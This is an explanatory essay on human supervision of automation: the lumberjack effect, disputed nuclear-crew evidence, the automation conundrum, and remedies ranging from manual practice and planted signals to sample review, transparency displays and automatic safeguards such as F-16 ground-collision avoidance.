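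In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the machine works, but worsens performance when the machine fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014.

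Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis relied on rankings. For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, and used a statistic called Kendall's tau (τ) to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

An experiment with four degrees of automation has six pairs of conditions. If people did worse with more automation in five pairs and better in one, τ is (1 − 5) / 6, or about −0.67. The averages across experiments were:

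| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the effects are, so a designer cannot use a τ of −0.34 to predict whether takeover would last one second longer or ten. The workload result was borderline, and only five of the nine experiments that included a breakdown found that people did worse with more automation.

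The contrast was much sharper in six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed the situation with one that also chose what to do. τ was +0.68 for normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is less certain, because at most three of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Still, it fits Endsley and Kiris's idea that people who make the choices already know what is going on when the machine stops. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* also fits this idea, as it found that people responded faster when they kept the final decision to release a weapon.

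The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the idea that a medium level of automation is best. It found no level below which designers could add automation without making takeover worse. It recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions if takeover is a serious concern.

### Nuclear crews who did not show it

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. During the work, a valve failed to close, much as one had at Three Mile Island.

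The crews handled the fault about equally well in all four conditions, and their workload did not change measurably. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this did not properly test the lumberjack effect, because the automation never failed. The valve stuck, but the computerised procedures kept working, and a working aid ought to help people deal with a stuck valve. In a proper test, the procedures themselves would disappear or recommend a wrong step.

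More automation could easily make an emergency harder to handle when the automation itself shuts off, and easier when something else fails and the automation still works. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. At Three Mile Island, the plant developed a fault, and the emergency cooling worked as designed until the operators cut it back.

The other objections concern measurement. Jamieson and Skraaning assessed situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews may also be too few to show a difference, and the experiment did not measure performance in normal operation. Since every scenario included a stuck valve, the crews were unlikely to be surprised by one after the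 first scenario.

The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. In the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning report that crews felt more out of the loop with more automation, a statistically clear effect. With so few crews, the ratings may have picked up a problem that the performance measures missed, though it is reasonable to give more weight to what the crews did than to how they felt. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion.

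Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism of the meta-analysis is also good. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it depended on the degree of automation. But one had only six participants and another had only three per condition, so these two could have missed even a large effect.

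Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the degree of automation means much in a real workplace. When they tried to rank six realistic nuclear scenarios by how automated they were, they could justify almost any order by changing how they counted. Several airlines gave pilots a fixed scale of automation levels, then dropped it because pilots use the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in many combinations. For example, a cockpit with only the autopilot on isn't clearly more or less automated than one with only the automatic throttle on.

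More automation does not always make takeover worse. The trade-off is fairly well established for people with a few hours' training who have to take over from a machine that was making their decisions. It has not been settled for professionals, because accidents show that experienced crews can take over badly, but not whether they would have done better with a little less automation.

### The automation conundrum

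Endsley, who ran the 1995 experiment with the failing expert system, describes a broader problem she calls the *automation conundrum*. As *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* summarizes it, the more robust automation becomes, the less aware people are of their situation and the less likely they are to take over when they need to. This can happen even if the machine does the same tasks as before and just fails less often.

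A worse takeover does not necessarily mean a more dangerous system. Suppose a machine fails ten times a year and its supervisor rescues nine of the ten, leaving one accident. Engineers then improve it so that it fails only once a year, and the supervisor, who is now out of practice, has a 30 per cent chance of a rescue. The expected number of accidents is

1 × 0.7 = 0.7 a year,

so the system is safer although the supervisor has become much worse. But if the engineers had only halved the failures, to five a year, and the chance of a rescue had dropped to 70 per cent, there would be 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 accidents. The riskiest improvement is one that makes people relax more than it deserves.

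### How far each remedy has got

Some remedies try to keep the supervisor ready, and others make the supervisor less necessary. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|
| Returning the task to the person at intervals | Laboratory experiments |
| Switching automation on only when demand is high | Laboratory experiments |
| Inserting artificial signals | Routine use in airport baggage screening |
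| Forcing review of a sample of cases | Proposed for AI-assisted cyber defence |
| Displaying the machine's state and limits | Simulators, with mixed results |
| Stopping or recovering automatically | Routine use in railways, reactors and fighter aircraft |

Airports use artificial signals every day, which shows that this remedy is practical but not necessarily that it improves detection. That effect is easier to test in a laboratory.

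### Giving the task back for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments. Participants watched an automated engine display while steering and managing fuel for three half-hour sessions. Everyone missed many of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, while a comparison group kept the automation throughout. Those who had done the task by hand caught significantly more failures afterwards. Returning the task only to people who had been monitoring poorly also worked.

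Ten minutes of manual work may remind people what a fault looks like, or show them that they share responsibility for catching it. The experiment was too short to show how long the benefit lasts, so a railway or an airline cannot use it to decide how often to hand the task back to its operators.

After the two London Underground incidents, Young suggested in the article for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) that periods of manual driving might offset underload. Michèle Rieth makes a similar proposal for air traffic controllers in ERA's *New form of teamwork*. Some controllers dislike software that works out the best order for arriving aircraft, because it takes away the part of the job they most enjoy. Rieth suggests that they order the aircraft themselves in calm traffic and let the software help when traffic is heavy. That would give them practice when a slow decision does little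 harm. Neither article reports a trial, but *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design* (Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann, 2024) reports an experiment on letting people in work such as air traffic control decide for themselves when to delegate.

The main difficulty with manual control is timing. Taking over when little is happening relieves a supervisor's boredom most, but gives little practice at handling a crisis. Manual work can also be less accurate, and van den Eijkel (2025) concluded from a flying experiment that manual control does not necessarily help pilots detect problems that the displays do not show.

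### Switching automation on when demand is high

Adaptive automation can also shift control between the person and the machine according to the situation or the person's condition. It can take over work when the person is busy, or give work back to rouse them when they are inattentive.

*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared these two approaches in a driving simulator. Thirty-one people drove along an empty road at a fixed 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times. In the manual condition they steered throughout. In the backup condition they normally steered, but the automation took over after they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds and gave the steering back once they had watched the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the forced condition the automation normally steered, but it handed control to the drivers when they looked away.

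The forced condition may sound perverse, but many cars with driver assistance respond to inattention in roughly this way. The medians were:

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

In the 5-metre-wide lane, a car 2 metres wide crosses the edge when it is more than 1.5 metres off centre. So even with the backup, the typical participant would have left the lane at least once, but only slightly. The forced condition had the highest average on this measure, though its difference from manual driving could have been due to chance. Some of its errors may also have come from the equipment, because the steering wheel did not move while the automation steered, so the car could swerve when the driver got control back.

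People looked away from the road more when they had the backup. The experiment could not measure the risk of this, because the road was empty and the automation never failed. In a real car, the system would need an eye-tracking camera that worked for every driver and steering that was reliable when nobody was watching the road.

Another choice is whether the person or the system decides when to hand over work. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 24 US Army aviators, who did several cockpit-like tasks on a computer while a model estimated their workload. The aviators understood the situation much better when handovers were voluntary than when they were forced by the system. With voluntary handovers, they also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking a task it was already doing.

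Rieth and colleagues use the term *adaptable automation* for systems in which the person decides when and how much to delegate. This avoids sudden handovers, but it gives a person who is already overloaded another decision to make. People may also keep the interesting work and delegate the dull work, regardless of what would be safest.

### Planting signals for people to find

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so software adds images of weapons to their X-rays. After a screener reports or misses one, the software identifies it as artificial. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets their managers measure how well they do.

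It should also make screeners more willing to report what they see. Signal detection theory makes this precise. For a watcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and minds both kinds equally, the best response criterion is

β = (1 − *p*) / *p*,

where *p* is the share of cases that contain a signal. If one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, β is 9,999, and the watcher should report a weapon only on overwhelming evidence. If planted images raise the share to one in 50, β falls to 49.

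For a watcher with a sensitivity (d′) of 3, this change raises the detection rate from about 6 per cent to 58 per cent, and the false-alarm rate from about two in a million bags to one in 390. A real screener minds missing a bomb far more than opening a harmless suitcase, so the actual rates would differ, but both would still rise.

The vigilance studies in the National Research Council's review support the reasoning, since people detected more signals when signals were common. It is harder to show that planted images help screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. A screener might also learn to recognise the planted images by their sharp edges or familiar shapes, and score highly without getting better at finding real bombs.

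Planting signals suits work that comes as a stream of separate cases. A false dial reading in a power station could lead an operator to take a harmful action, so operators have to practise in a simulator instead. Anthropic could safely plant dangerous commands in its experiment because the software never ran them. But planted signals take up time, which leaves someone who is already overloaded with less time for real ones.

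### Reviewing a sample

If people cannot check everything, a system can handle most cases itself and require them to examine a few properly. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crews who oversee AI-assisted cyber defence. A technician who also handles weapons and tracks other vessels would monitor alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many of the alerts are trivial, and some never clear, so technicians learn to ignore the display.

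The proposed software would estimate the technician's workload from what the submarine is doing. For example, it would show fewer minor alerts when there are more than 15 nearby vessels or a torpedo in the water, because these indicate a high workload. It would show more when an outside connection is active, because an intruder could be using the connection. The software would record every case it handled alone and regularly make the technician review some of them. Conklin and colleagues include these reviews because hiding alerts could otherwise lead the crew to trust the software too much.

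Nobody has tested whether this works. The workload estimate is a set of rules that still need checking against how well people review alerts. The software might also hide a warning during the manoeuvre in which an attack would do the most damage. Using the outside connection as a separate signal reduces that risk but does not remove it.

A sample is better at revealing a recurring fault than at catching a particular mistake. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, one in 500 is wrong, and a person reviews 20 chosen at random. Over 30 days they see 600 decisions, and the chance that at least one is wrong is

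1 − 0.998⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 70 per cent.

During that month, about 60 wrong decisions go through, and the person sees only one or two of them and may not recognise the error. If they notice 39 per cent of those they see, as programmers did with silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 37 per cent.

Sampling therefore suits decisions that someone can reverse later. It gives the reviewer time to think, unlike a stream of urgent requests. Reviewing the riskiest cases would find more mistakes than reviewing random ones, but only if the software can identify which cases are risky. A few random cases are still worth including to check whether it can.

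### Showing what the machine is doing

At Three Mile Island, a light showing the valve's real position would have helped and cost almost nothing. In a talk for NASA, Wickens suggested that the same idea might reduce the trade-off in general. He hoped that *transparency*, meaning displays that make the automation's workings visible, would improve people's response to failures without losing the benefits of automation. He called this a "free lunch", with a question mark.

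The results so far are mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays helped with automation that controls individual components. The benefit did not appear in a further experiment, in which the automation carried out whole procedures. One possible reason is that a person can see at a glance whether a pump is running, but has to follow a chain of reasoning to judge whether the next step in a procedure is right.

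In a study by Vogl and colleagues, a transparent display, which showed what the automation was doing and why, increased Army aviators' workload. The aviators also monitored the other systems less well, understood the situation less well, and were worse at predicting what would happen next. The best results came from a plain display with voluntary handovers. The researchers recommend showing explanations only on demand or at certain stages of a task. Similarly, control rooms have limits on alarm rates because even correct information can arrive too fast to use.

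People can also come to rely too much on a helpful display. In an air traffic control simulation with 192 participants, one tool highlighted aircraft in danger of colliding and another resolved the conflict. When people had both tools and only the second failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without the highlighting, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when both failed, their miss rate was 15 points higher than that of people who had never had the highlighting, apparently because they had learned to look at the aircraft that the software highlighted.

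Good displays are still worthwhile, but they should show raw information, such as a valve's position, separately from the machine's interpretation of it. Otherwise a fault that causes the automation to err can also mislead the person checking it.

### Making takeover unnecessary

A machine that can make itself safe, most simply by stopping, does not need a person to respond within seconds. Rieth quotes a railway motto, "A standing train is a safe train". If an automatic signalling system lacks the data it needs or develops a fault, it keeps the signals at stop until a person has sorted out the problem. The person still has to take over, but the passengers are not in danger in the meantime.

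This works only where stopping is safe. A Waymo car that stops in an intersection can block an ambulance. A nuclear reactor can shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat, which is why the Davis-Besse crew had to restore the water so quickly after an automatic shutdown. An airliner in flight cannot stop the way a train can.

Some aircraft can get out of immediate danger without the pilot's help. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that prevents collisions with the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had blacked out in a hard turn and could not have responded to a warning.

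The ground collision system waits until almost the last moment to act, so it rarely interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose. This matters because pilots switch off safeguards that annoy them. The system also has a narrow task with a clear answer that doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving.

Automatic intervention is harder in driving, because braking for a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash. Uber suppressed hard braking for this reason and relied on an operator who was not watching. False alarms matter less for Anthropic's automatic check on coding agents, since blocking a harmless command usually causes only a delay.

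An automatic safeguard can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, software designed to stop the nose from rising too far responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crews could not regain control, and 346 people died. The steam valves that wrongly closed at Davis-Besse also made an emergency worse. A safeguard therefore needs independent sensors, limits on what it can do and a way for people to override it. The override brings back some of the original problem, because someone must quickly judge whether the safeguard is right.

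A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. An autopilot that stops working changes the flight, but a collision system that stops working changes nothing until the pilot needs it. If hidden failures occur on average once in *M* years and technicians test the system every *T* years, the chance that it is out of order when needed is roughly

*T* / (2*M*),

provided that *T* is much shorter than *M*. With one hidden failure every ten years and a test once a year, the chance is about 5 per cent. With a test every month, it is about 0.4 per cent.

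So someone must still maintain the safeguard, but people are much better suited to this than to watching for its failure. A technician can test it at a planned time, with a checklist and a clear result, and can stop to ask a colleague if something looks wrong. The test must cover the whole chain from sensor to brake or valve, and someone must update the safeguard when the plant, road or software around it changes.
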